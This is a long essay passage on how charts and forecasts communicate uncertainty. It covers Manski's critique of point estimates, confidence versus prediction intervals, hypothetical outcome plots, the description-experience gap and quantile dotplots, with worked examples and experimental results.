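In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), the economist Charles Manski criticizes governments for leaving people to guess the error in estimates used for large decisions. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for the US Congress how proposed laws would affect the federal budget. In 2010, the CBO and Congress's tax committee staff predicted that the year's health care legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The economist Alan Auerbach had written that, for similar estimates of tax changes, an honest forecaster could sometimes report half the figure or twice as much. For the health care legislation, that range would be $69 billion to $276 billion.

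Manski calls a prediction a "conventional certitude" when people generally accept it as true although it may not be. He expects some users to believe official figures and others to recognize that the figures may be wrong and make their own guesses about the error. The road managers fell into the same two groups. Users who believe the figures will tend to agree with one another, but those who guess at the error may not.

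Believing a number too firmly also rules out some sensible choices. An investor who treats forecasts of returns as exact has no reason to diversify, and will put everything into stocks or bonds, whichever has the higher forecast. Someone who thinks they know the answer also has no reason to pay for better information. Manski suggested that the CBO publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, or a fan chart like the Bank of England's, which shows a range of possible growth rates. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that official statistics still included rather little information about uncertainty, despite the Bank's example. It found no studies of how communicating uncertainty about economic statistics affects people's behaviour, so Manski's argument about economic statistics is based on theory.

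### Why do authors leave uncertainty out?

Point estimates are also common in published charts. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, counted 612 charts that organizations such as *The Economist*, the Pew Foundation and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published online in February 2019. Of these, 449 presented data from which readers were meant to draw wider conclusions, but only 14 showed uncertainty visually.

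Hullman also surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 prominent designers. Most thought that charts should show uncertainty more often, yet over a third of those surveyed had shown it in at most a tenth of their own. When Hullman asked why they had left out uncertainty they had planned to include, 53 of 85 said they did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers. Forty said they lacked the information, 22 did not know how to calculate it, and 15 did not want to make the data seem questionable. Hullman recruited the survey respondents on Twitter and suspects that people who care about uncertainty were more likely to answer.

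The fear of confusing people has some basis, since readers can mistake an interval for a fixed quantity. But LeClerc's students made better decisions when given a percentage, and Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that the benefits of numerical uncertainty do not depend on higher education. Manski considers the stronger fear that the public cannot cope with uncertainty at all. Psychologists describe severe intolerance of uncertainty as part of an anxiety disorder that affects at most about 7% of people during their lives. Students in the road-salting experiments generally trusted forecasts more when they included a chance of freezing. That is less reassuring for an author whose main conclusion would disappear once readers saw the error, and some of Hullman's respondents admitted leaving uncertainty out for that reason.

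Acting on a single number also saves effort, and Manski shows when that is reason enough to do it. Suppose results range from 0 to 1, and someone puts a probability of *α* on the predicted situation being the true one. In that situation, the best option gives a result of 1 and the next best gives 0.8. By also considering other situations, the person could gain at most 0.8*α* + (1 − *α*) − *α*, which is 1 − 1.2*α*. If *α* is 0.9, this is negative, so the obvious choice is already the best and more thought would be wasted. If *α* is 0.5, the person could gain up to 0.4. The shortcut is therefore justified only when the prediction is very likely to be right or considering other situations would take a great deal of effort.

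Sometimes people also need to agree on a number. The US government divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states by census count, and it could not do so if every state used its own estimate. Manski accepts this argument for official accounts but points out that an agency can publish the agreed number with its likely error.

Hullman's own reply argues that showing uncertainty should make readers' interpretations more alike, because it leaves them less to guess. One of her examples is a chart of the average political attitudes of Democrats and Republicans in 2004 and 2014. The chart doesn't show how much the averages might vary by chance, so each reader has to guess this before deciding whether a shift means anything. Her argument is convincing for readers who do guess, but those who take the averages as exact may already agree with one another, and seeing the uncertainty could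 divide them.

A forecast that shows only one number doesn't have to show the best estimate. Raftery recommends a single percentile where it suits the decision, as with the whaling quota. With a forecast of 35°F and a standard deviation of 3.6°F, the low has a one-in-six chance of being below about 31.5°F. A road manager who faces the $6,000 penalty could see that this number is below freezing and salt the roads. But a manager who faces a $3,000 penalty needs the temperature that the low has a one-in-three chance of falling below. That is about 33.5°F, which is above freezing, so this manager should not salt.

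## Why do averages make outcomes and behaviour look more certain than they are?

A forecast low of 33°F is a prediction for one night, and most readers know from experience that the actual low may be different. Many other point estimates, such as how late a bus runs or how much a treatment helps, are averages over separate cases, and readers more easily forget how much those cases differ.

Suppose a bus runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 minutes late on five mornings. Its mean delay is 4 minutes, which doesn't show how much the delays varied or which morning each occurred on. A chart that shows the mean as a solid bar would look the same if the bus had been exactly 4 minutes late every morning, though it was never 4 minutes late. A rider who trusted the chart and reached the stop 4 minutes after the scheduled time would have missed the bus on four mornings and waited 10 minutes on the fifth.

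The shape used to draw an average can also mislead readers. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (Holder and Xiong, 2022) cites research in which about one person in five thought the tip of a bar marked the outer limit of the data rather than the average. People also tend to think that values inside the bar are more likely than values beyond it, and the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that error bars do little to correct this. *Croissant Charts* (Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla, 2026) cites studies in which readers made a similar mistake with intervals and box plots, assuming that values inside the drawn boundary were more probable than those just outside it.

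### Uncertainty about the average and variation around it

We can know an average very precisely and still be unable to predict a single case. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes inferential uncertainty, which is how precisely we know a statistic such as a mean, from outcome uncertainty, which is how much individual outcomes vary. More data reduces inferential uncertainty but not outcome uncertainty.

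Their example is a game in which players slide boulders across ice. An ordinary boulder slides 100 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The standard error, which measures how far the average of *n* slides typically falls from the true average, is 15.3/√*n*. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, while a 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side. If the measured average is exactly 100 metres, the intervals are:

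| Slides measured | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.53 m | 97.0 to 103.0 m | 70 to 130 m |
| 1,000 | 0.48 m | 99.1 to 100.9 m | 70 to 130 m |
| 10,000 | 0.15 m | 99.7 to 100.3 m | 70 to 130 m |

Someone who has measured 10,000 slides knows the average to within about 30 centimetres, but the next slide is still just as hard to predict. A reader who sees only the confidence interval could work out the prediction interval by multiplying the width by the square root of the number of slides. For 1,000 slides, that makes the bars about 32 times as long, and few people would do this by eye.

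Error bars also look the same whichever kind of uncertainty they show. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% came with no explanation.

Scientists can also be too confident about the average itself. Hullman, Kay and colleagues note in *Imagining Replications* that many scientists expect the average from a repeated experiment to fall inside the original 95% confidence interval 95% of the time. But both averages contain error. If the two experiments are the same size, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, so the second average falls inside the first interval only about 83% of the time. Lay readers made the opposite mistake in a crowdsourced study that Hofman and colleagues cite, greatly overestimating how much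 averages would vary from one sample to another.

### How much would you pay for a better boulder?

Hofman and colleagues tested whether the choice of interval affects decisions. They asked people online to imagine competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther and win 250 Ice Dollars. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100, with the same standard deviation. Some saw the two averages with 95% confidence intervals and others with 95% prediction intervals. Participants then said how much they would pay to rent the special boulder and how likely they thought they were to win with it.

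The special boulder wins 57% of the time, so it is worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cares only about the average payoff. The study included 1,743 participants who passed an attention check. When the caption matched the chart, those who saw confidence intervals put their chance of winning at 86% on average and would pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder. Those who saw prediction intervals said 67% and would pay 50.

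People's offers roughly matched their beliefs. With an 86% chance of winning, the boulder would be worth 90 Ice Dollars, and with a 67% chance it would be worth 42.5. Most of the overpayment therefore seems to come from misjudging the odds rather than from a taste for gambling.

In other groups, the caption described both intervals, although the chart still showed only one. The gap between offers narrowed, but people whose chart showed confidence intervals would still pay 72 Ice Dollars, compared with 54 for those whose chart showed prediction intervals.

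These results are averages too. The effect sizes that Hofman and colleagues report imply that offers from people who saw the same chart had a standard deviation of about 50 Ice Dollars, more than the difference of 30 between the charts' average offers. If offers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw confidence intervals would outbid a randomly chosen one who saw prediction intervals only about two times in three. For this reason, Hofman and colleagues drew their own results with both kinds of error bar. They admit that the effect still looked larger to them with standard errors, although they knew it was the same.

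A second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, measured how much people thought the slides varied. Participants placed 100 balls in 20 bins to show how far they expected 100 slides of each boulder to go. They judged the averages well whichever chart they had seen. For the 104-metre boulder and its rival, the standard deviation of each person's 100 balls averaged about 17.5 metres for people who had seen prediction intervals or a hypothetical outcome plot (HOP), fairly close to the true 15.3. It averaged only about 11 metres for those who had seen confidence intervals.

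The 11-metre figure probably hides large differences between readers. If everyone had imagined a standard deviation of 11 metres, they should have put the chance of winning at about 60%. But the most common answer among people who saw confidence intervals was close to 100%, which makes sense only if those who gave it thought the two boulders' sliding distances hardly overlapped. Some of them may have mistaken the confidence interval for the range of individual slides.

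Drawing the confidence intervals on an axis from 70 to 130 metres lowered the average offer from 88 Ice Dollars to 70, still above the 52 for prediction intervals. When the special boulder's average rose to 116 metres, the true chance of winning rose by 19 percentage points, to 76%. Estimates of that chance rose by about 10 points among people who saw prediction intervals or HOPs, but by only 3 among those who saw ordinary confidence intervals, many of whom had already been nearly certain of winning.

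Confidence intervals are better suited to decisions that are repeated many times. A player who competed 1,000 times with the 104-metre boulder would win about 570 times, give or take 16, and would care mostly about whether the 4-metre advantage was real. A health service that treats thousands of patients is in a similar position. A person who competes once, or who is choosing their own treatment, needs to know how much single outcomes vary.

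### Do experts make the same mistake?

Decision Science News' post on the same research, *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects*, summarised the mistake as "People confuse a well-estimated mean with a certain outcome". Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023), tested whether experts make it too, in three preregistered experiments with participants including medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Everyone saw the same findings, but the charts showed only inferential uncertainty, only the variation of outcomes, or both. Experts who saw only inferential uncertainty could significantly overestimate the effects of treatments. Charts that showed both led to more accurate judgments and did not appear to change readers' other impressions of the research on average.

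The mistake could matter a great deal in medicine. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a trial with an average benefit of 0.25 and confidence limits of ±0.01, which looks conclusive. But if patients' responses have a standard deviation of 0.50, 31% of patients are worse off, from Φ(−0.25/0.50). A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce that share.

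In another case, hardly anyone responds to the treatment. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) describes a simulated trial with 50,000 participants in which a treatment cures 3% of people, harms 1% and does nothing for the other 96%. The estimated average effect is a gain of 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 2.2, so the treatment clearly works on average. Yet the 95% prediction interval for its effect on one person contains only zero. Patients who saw this average might all expect a small improvement, but almost everyone is either cured or unaffected.

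### Averages of groups of people

Readers may take the average for a group of people as a description of everyone in it. Holder and Xiong tested whether charts that hide the variation within groups change how readers explain the differences between groups. In their first experiment, participants saw wages for four groups of restaurant waiting staff. Some saw a bar chart of the averages. Others saw a jitter plot, which marked each group's average and showed each person as a dot, shifted sideways at random to reduce overlap.

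Participants then rated explanations from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Some explanations were personal, such as that people in Group A probably work harder than people in Group D. Others were external, such as that Group A probably works in more expensive restaurants. The charts gave no evidence for either kind. Two more experiments compared other charts, using household income, literacy scores and life expectancy:

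| Chart that hid more variation | Chart that showed more | Participants in the experiment | Extra agreement with personal explanations when variation was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | Jitter plot | 329 | 7.1 points |
| Dots for averages only | Prediction intervals | 434 | 7.3 points |
| Dots for averages only | Jitter plot | The same 434 | 5.1 points (not significant) |
| Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | 281 | 5.1 points |

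The comparison between dots and prediction intervals rules out the shape of the bars as the cause. In a fourth experiment, with 266 participants, it made no difference whether the groups in a jitter plot were the same size.

The effects were small, and participants in every experiment agreed more with external explanations than with personal ones, by about 13 to 16 points. The charts did not significantly change agreement with external explanations. However, the experiment comparing confidence and prediction intervals is weak evidence that hiding variation encourages personal explanations in particular, because the effects on personal and external explanations did not differ significantly. No participant had to make a decision about a person. An employer who assumed each applicant matched their group's average would treat very different applicants alike, and the employer's decisions would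 look consistent.

### When readers turn a range into a fixed number

Showing variation doesn't help readers who don't recognize it. Savelli and Joslyn use the term "deterministic construal error" for mistaking a mark of uncertainty for a fixed quantity. As they recount in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), they discovered the error by accident after showing people a weather forecast with a bracket around each temperature to mark an 80% interval. A prominent key explained every number. Yet when asked for the most likely daytime high and night-time low, 36% of participants gave the top of the bracket as the high and the bottom as the low. They thought the bracket showed the change in temperature between day and night, which many weather websites show.

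Savelli and Joslyn then tried to prevent the error by redesigning the chart. They replaced the solid bracket with broken lines and with a bar that had blurred ends. They turned the bracket around, moved the key inside the forecast and drew a line to show the real change from day to night. They also removed the end points and gave only the best forecast with a plus-or-minus figure. People made the error at about the same rate with each design. When they replaced the chart with text, 94% of people identified the right temperatures.

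Mistaking the lower end of an interval for the forecast low can divide people who would otherwise agree. For example, a forecast might give a low of 36°F with an 80% interval from 31°F to 41°F. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance of 32°F or lower is about 15%, just under the 17% at which the road managers should salt. Managers who read the interval correctly and compare the costs will leave the roads alone, while those who think the low will be 31°F will salt them. If 36% of managers misread the interval, the variance of the group's choices is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25, although everyone has the same costs and has seen the same interval.

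Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people prefer to read a forecast as certain because that leaves them only one outcome to think about. Experience with similar charts makes this reading more tempting, even for professionals. In one study they review, a third of professional weather forecasters who saw a map of the chance of rain took stronger colours to mean more rain. People misread text too. Most German respondents who saw a 30% chance of rain thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Researchers often miss such errors because they tell participants beforehand that a chart shows uncertainty.

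The brackets were useful despite the errors. People who saw them made better decisions about freeze warnings than people who saw only a single temperature, and did about as well as those who had the interval in text. People who saw only the single temperature expected a wider range of temperatures than those who saw the interval, so a single number doesn't always make the future look more certain. People have plenty of experience of wrong weather forecasts, whereas the boulder players had never seen a slide, so averages are probably most misleading when readers have little experience of the individual cases.

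### Steady totals from random choices

Averages can hide randomness in people's behaviour in the same way. If each driver in a group independently chooses between two routes every morning, taking route A with a probability of 0.22, the share of drivers on route A has a standard deviation of √(0.22 × 0.78/*n*), where *n* is the number of drivers. For 30 drivers this is 7.6 percentage points, so the share will be between about 7% and 37% on most mornings. For 600 drivers it is 1.7 points, and the share will usually be between about 19% and 25%.

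The individual drivers are no more predictable than before, even though a chart of the 600 drivers' total would make their behaviour look like a settled habit. The chance that a driver takes a different route from the previous morning is 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or 34%, so on average about 206 of the 600 switch each day. Nearly as many switch in one direction as in the other, so the number on route A typically changes by only about 14.

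If 132 drivers always took route A and 468 never did, the average would be the same, but the total would not change from day to day. A mixture of habit and chance is harder to recognize. If half the drivers take route A on 4% of mornings and the other half on 40%, the average share is still 22%, and its standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if every driver had the same 22% chance. By a rough calculation, an observer would need about six months of daily totals to tell these two groups apart.

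Random choices cancel out only if people make them more or less independently. When something affects many drivers at once, such as rain or a forecast they all see, their choices may move together. With a correlation of just 0.05 between any two drivers' choices, the standard deviation of the share among 600 drivers would rise from 1.7 to 9.4 percentage points, and adding more drivers would barely reduce it. A planner who had seen only steady totals might be unprepared for swings that large.

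An animation of the total could still hide the randomness in individual drivers' choices. If each frame showed one possible share of 600 independent drivers taking route A, the number would hover around 22%, and a driver watching this forecast of other people's routes might conclude that the same fifth of them always took route A. If the animation instead showed a dot for each driver, coloured by route, about a third of the dots would change colour from one frame to the next, whereas none would if the same 132 drivers took route A every day. To draw the dots correctly, a designer would need records of the same drivers' choices on several mornings, not just daily totals.

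## What happens when people are shown samples of possible outcomes?

A hypothetical outcome plot (HOP) shows possible outcomes one at a time, so people can see the variation that an average hides. For each frame, a computer draws a new outcome from the forecast distribution and plots it as if it had happened. The axes stay fixed so that only the outcome moves. For a bus forecast, a mark might appear at 9 minutes, then at 6, then at 11.

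Viewers can estimate a probability by counting frames. If the bus comes before minute 8 in 5 of 20 frames, the chance is about 25%. They don't need to know what a standard deviation is or what the length of a bar means. But viewers see only some of the possible outcomes and have to combine the frames in their heads, as Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) point out in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*.

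### Comparing two uncertain quantities

Separate error bars for two buses show how much each bus's travel time varies, but not whether the two vary together. Suppose bus A is 1 minute faster than bus B on average, and each bus's travel time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If *r* is the correlation between the two times, their difference has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2(1 − *r*)) minutes. With no correlation, this is 4.2 minutes, and A is faster on 59% of days. If the buses get stuck in the same traffic and *r* is 0.95, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.95 minutes, and A is faster on 85% of days.

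The error bars would look the same in both cases. In a HOP, each frame can show both buses' times on one simulated day, so a viewer can count how often A beats the other bus. This works only if the designer samples the two times together, because sampling them separately would lose the correlation.

Hullman and her co-authors tested such comparisons with 288 people online. A third of them saw error bars covering 95% of the values, a third saw violin plots (density plots mirrored to make a symmetrical shape), and a third saw HOPs with a new frame every 0.4 seconds. The plots showed the amounts of different chemicals in vials of seawater. Participants said in how many vials out of 100 there would be more of chemical B than of chemical A, and earned a small bonus for correct answers. In the last task, B had to exceed two other chemicals. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

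| Task | Correct answer | HOPs | Violin plots | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B averages 5 more, standard deviations of 15 | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.95 | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B averages 10 more, standard deviations of 10 | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B averages 5 more, standard deviations of 2 | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| B exceeds both A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

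People who saw the static charts did badly on every task, even though only the second task involved a correlation that those charts left out. When the correct answer was 76%, more than half of the people shown error bars gave answers about 50 points too low. Many people answered below 50% even though B clearly had the higher average. The researchers suspected a fault in their instructions but found none. They think some people may have answered an easier question, such as how far apart the averages were.

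Hypothetical outcome plots (HOPs) were worse than error bars for estimating the average of a single quantity that varied a lot. When the standard deviation was 17, people's estimates were off by an average of 9.6 units with HOPs and 2.1 with error bars, which mark the average directly. A designer who knows which comparison matters could also plot the difference between A and B, or print the probability.

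Average error mixes bias with disagreement, so it only indirectly measures the spread of readings. If answers are 11 points from the truth on average, they can't be more than 11 points from their own median on average. But an average error of 38 points could mean that people disagreed widely or that most made the same mistake. In pilot data that Hullman and colleagues used to plan the experiment, the standard deviation of people's average errors was 11 points with HOPs and 18 with error bars, so accuracy varied less from person to person with HOPs.

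### How many frames are enough?

Many tests of displays have asked people to read probabilities rather than make paid decisions, as *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) notes. When people have to choose, random frames can add to the spread. Suppose A beats B in 70% of frames and each viewer independently picks whichever won more of the frames they watched. The table compares these viewers with viewers who match probabilities instead:

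| Frames watched | Pick B if they follow the majority | Variance of their choices | Pick B if they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.21 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.14 | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 0.05 | 30% |

If a display simply stated that A had a 70% chance of winning, everyone who wanted to pick the more likely winner would pick A. With a HOP, some of them pick B because B happened to win most of the frames they saw. This is sampling error, and watching for longer reduces it. Watching for longer doesn't reduce matching, because viewers who match still pick B 30% of the time, even as they learn more precisely that A wins 70% of the time. A researcher couldn't distinguish viewers who match from those who pick whichever option won most often after one frame, but could after fifteen, which take six seconds at the speed that Hullman and colleagues used.

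If viewers get new frames every time, sampling error adds to within-person variance, since the same person may pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday. If an app instead played the same recorded frames to everyone, viewers who watched the first five would all make the same choice, but about one recording in six would lead them all to pick B.

Participants in the seawater experiment watched a median of 89 frames per screen, which took about 36 seconds. If people watched that many frames and picked whichever option won more of them, hardly anyone would pick the wrong option when A had a 70% chance of winning each frame, but 17% would when A had a 55% chance.

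Sampling error also matters when a probability is close to a break-even point. Road managers who follow the one-in-six rule will all salt if they read that the chance of freezing is 20%. If they instead watch a HOP and salt when more than a sixth of the frames show ice, about 19% of them will leave the roads unsalted even after 89 frames.

Watching more frames reduces sampling error only slowly. If the true probability is 66%, a viewer who counts perfectly has a 95% chance of estimating it to within 19 percentage points after 25 frames, and to within 9 points after 100.

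On the first task in the seawater experiment, people's average error was 11 points, while counting 89 frames perfectly would have given an average error of about 4. Neither the number of frames people watched nor the time they spent significantly affected their errors. Much of the error therefore seems to come from how people combined the frames, and showing them more frames would not necessarily help.

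In informal pilots, some people counted silently and others formed an impression another way. Kale (2022), in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Reasoning with Uncertainty Visualizations*, identifies another strategy, watching how often the draws change order. If A wins 70% of frames, the order changes in 42% of pairs of consecutive frames, compared with 50% if A and B are evenly matched. This small difference would be hard to notice, so someone using this strategy might reach a different conclusion from someone who counted wins in the same frames.

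### Telling two trends apart

Samples can also make people's judgments more accurate and more consistent. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues) adapted a *New York Times* article about how chance affects monthly job figures. Participants played a newspaper editor who saw a chart of the jobs added in each month of a simulated year and decided whether the job market was growing. Two reference displays beside the chart showed what a year might look like with and without growth.

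The researchers measured the strength of the evidence as the base-10 logarithm of how many times likelier the year's figures were under one trend than under the other. Evidence of 2 means that one trend was 100 times likelier to produce those figures. They then fitted each person's answers with a psychometric function, a curve that relates accuracy to the strength of the evidence. If we ignore lapses of attention, the curve is

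P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5 × Φ((*x* − *t*)/*s*),

where *x* is the strength of the evidence, *t* is the threshold at which the person is right 75% of the time, and *s* measures the noise in their perception of the evidence. A small *s* gives a steep slope, which means that the person goes from guessing to near certainty over a narrow range of evidence.

For example, suppose two people both have a threshold of 3. The one with *s* = 1 is right 58% of the time when the evidence is 2 and 92% of the time when it is 4. The one with *s* = 4 is right 70% and 80% of the time. With the stronger evidence, the variance of the first person's choices is 0.07 and the second person's is 0.16. Below the threshold, the first person is slightly less consistent than the second, so the slope alone doesn't determine how much someone's choices vary.

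In the first experiment, 50 people each made 60 judgments with HOPs as the reference displays and 60 with error bars. A program made the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes, to keep it near the limit of each person's ability. The average threshold was 0.68 lower with HOPs, so people could do equally well with a likelihood ratio about a fifth as large. The noise in people's judgments, *s*, did not reliably differ between the displays. It tended to be lower in each person's second set of judgments, whichever display they were using, which suggests that practice affected it more than the display did.

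Even if *s* doesn't change, a lower threshold makes choices more consistent when the evidence is fairly strong. Someone with *s* = 2 and a threshold of 3 would be right 75% of the time when the evidence was 3. Lowering the threshold by 0.68 would raise this to 82% and reduce the variance of their choices from 0.19 to 0.15.

The second experiment compared HOPs with a static chart that drew 50 sample lines together, and each person used only one display. The average threshold was 1.22 lower with HOPs that changed every 0.4 seconds than with the static chart. When the HOPs changed every 0.1 seconds, the advantage was smaller and not reliable. Again, the displays did not reliably differ in *s*.

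Most people had similar thresholds whichever display they used. The difference between displays came largely from a minority, mostly users of the static chart, who hardly responded to the evidence. Kale and colleagues concluded that animation at a suitable speed made people's sensitivity more alike. HOPs may therefore reduce between-person variance by helping people who would otherwise hardly respond. But participants in these experiments saw the same two trends repeatedly, so they had far more frames to learn from than someone who glances at a forecast once.

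Animation can also hide patterns. In *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions*, Zhao and Berger (2025) showed people coloured maps drawn from a distribution in which the values in one region rose and fell together. People noticed this more often when the maps were side by side than when they were animated, especially if the region didn't stand out much from its surroundings. But the animation helped people mark the region more accurately, because every frame appeared in the same place. Participants could not replay the animation, so anyone who watched the wrong area at first might have missed the pattern. The experiment measured what people perceived but did not measure the spread of their choices.

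### Learning the odds from one's own draws

Psychologists were studying choices based on samples before HOPs had a name. In Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, the comparison is between people who read the odds of a gamble and people who have to discover them. The second group could draw outcomes from each option for as long as they liked before making one choice that counted. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give these results from the 2004 experiment, to which the last two columns add the variances they imply:

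| Gamble | Sure alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after drawing | Variance after reading | Variance after drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

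People who drew outcomes chose as if the rarer outcome mattered less to them than to people who read the odds. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. Although people drew different samples, their choices varied less than those of people who read the odds in three of the four problems. In the first problem, this was because more of them chose the alternative, which pays 3, over the gamble, which pays 3.2 on average.

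People drew a median of 15 outcomes in total, or about seven from each option if they divided them evenly. Seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an outcome whose probability is 10%. In the first problem, two people sampling from the same distribution could therefore sensibly make opposite choices. Someone who never drew the 32 would have seen only zeros from the gamble and would take the sure 3, while someone who drew it once in seven would have seen an average of 4.6 and could take the gamble.

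If everyone had chosen the option with the higher average in their own seven draws, about 52% would have taken the gamble. Only 20% did, so missed outcomes are probably not the whole explanation.

The meta-analysis covered more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. When people could stop whenever they wanted, they drew a median of 20 samples, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. The gap in choices was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared on one of Wulff and colleagues' two measures and shrank considerably on the other.

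People relied heavily on the outcomes they had seen. When they had missed a possible outcome, a median of 89% of their choices went to the option with the higher average in their own sample, compared with 66% when they had seen every outcome. Among people who read the odds, 55% of choices went to the option with the higher expected payoff.

Small samples also make options look more different than they are. The median difference between the two options' averages, as a share of the better option's average, was 40% in people's samples and 19% when calculated from the stated odds. Two people may therefore reach opposite conclusions and both find the choice easy. When one outcome is rare, though, many people miss it and make the same mistake, which can bring their choices closer together.

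Larger samples don't completely remove the gap. Wulff and colleagues looked at cases where the proportions people drew were within a tenth of the true probabilities, so that 9% or 11% counted as 10%. The gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough data to examine separately. One possible reason is that people give more weight to their latest draws, but only 10 of 21 studies found this. A viewer who watched a HOP long enough to see the correct proportions might still choose differently from someone who read them.

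In one study that Wulff and colleagues review, people typically drew 33 outcomes when the stakes were ten times higher, compared with 11 otherwise. In another, people typically drew only one outcome when they were competing with others, compared with 18 when they weren't. Someone in a hurry might likewise watch only a frame or two of a HOP, and sampling error is largest with so few frames.

The meta-analysis compares the shares of people who choose each option. Those shares are enough to calculate the total variance, but not how much of it comes from variation in each person's own choices.

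### Simulated investment returns

An investor's draws could be just as misleading. Suppose a risky fund returns 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a safe fund returns 2%. If investors each see ten randomly drawn years, about 26% of them will see the risky fund average less than 2%. With 100 years, that share falls to about 2%. If the investors also know the full distribution, they have less reason to rely on the years they happened to see.

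*The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) tested several ways of explaining a risky fund. Some people got numerical descriptions, some saw graphs and some sampled possible returns. Others used a "risk tool" that combined these formats, and this group put more money into the fund on average.

Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) described a distribution of returns to people and then let them draw samples from it, so the samples supplemented the stated odds. The simulated experience improved people's understanding of the risks and led them to choose riskier products, which they did not regret afterwards.

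The effect on behaviour may not last. *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2017) found that simulations seemed to change how people perceived risk in the short term but not how they invested over longer periods. People who started with a description took several investment periods to settle at allocations similar to those of people who started with simulations.

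*Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) also casts doubt on the benefits of the risk tool. Its four online studies, with 3,804 participants, tested whether the earlier findings extended to people with some investment experience and to "wicked" environments, where experience can be a poor guide to what comes next. The researchers reported a negative result for the risk tool and for the other ways of communicating risk that they tried.

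The main findings of these investment studies are about average risk-taking and understanding, so they don't show whether allocations varied more among investors who saw different draws.

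## Which displays make probability readings and decisions more consistent?

People who watch an animated sample may each see different draws from the same forecast. A quantile dotplot also shows outcomes that people can count, but everyone sees the same ones. Researchers have tested whether quantile dotplots help people read probabilities and make decisions more consistently.

### Building a quantile dotplot

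A quantile dotplot divides the forecast distribution into slices of equal probability and puts one dot in each. With 20 dots, each slice holds 5%, so the dots can go at the 2.5th percentile, the 7.5th and so on up to the 97.5th. The plot stacks neighbouring dots in columns, which are taller where outcomes are more likely.

Kay and colleagues considered placing the dots by random draws but found this too noisy. Suppose a bus's arrival time follows a bell curve centred on minute 10 with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, so it has a 16% chance of coming before minute 7. In 20 random draws, the number of dots before minute 7 would average 3.2, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.16 × 0.84) = 1.6. One rider could easily see two dots and read the chance as 10%, while another could see five and read it as 25%. With evenly spaced quantiles, every rider sees three dots.

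A 50-dot plot of the same forecast has its first four dots at about minutes 3.0, 4.4, 5.1 and 5.6. A rider who accepts missing 3 buses in 50 arrives just after the third dot, at about minute 5.3, when there is a 6% chance that the bus has already gone. A rider who accepts missing 10 in 50 counts ten dots and arrives at about minute 7.5. An interval plot would have to mark a different interval for each rider.

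### How consistently do people read probabilities?

Kay and colleagues tested four displays online with 541 people, 90% of whom already used the bus app OneBusAway. The displays were a density plot, dotplots with 20 and 100 dots, and a stripe plot, which marks 50 quantiles with thin vertical lines. Each person used every display once to answer two questions, such as how likely a bus was to come within ten minutes. The forecasts came from a statistical model of about two weeks of real arrivals in Seattle.

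An ordinary regression describes only how the average answer changes. Kay and colleagues used a beta regression, which suits answers between 0 and 1, with one equation for the average and another for the dispersion around it. In simplified form, the equations are

logit(average answer) = *a* + *b* × logit(true chance)

log(dispersion) = *c* + effect of the display,

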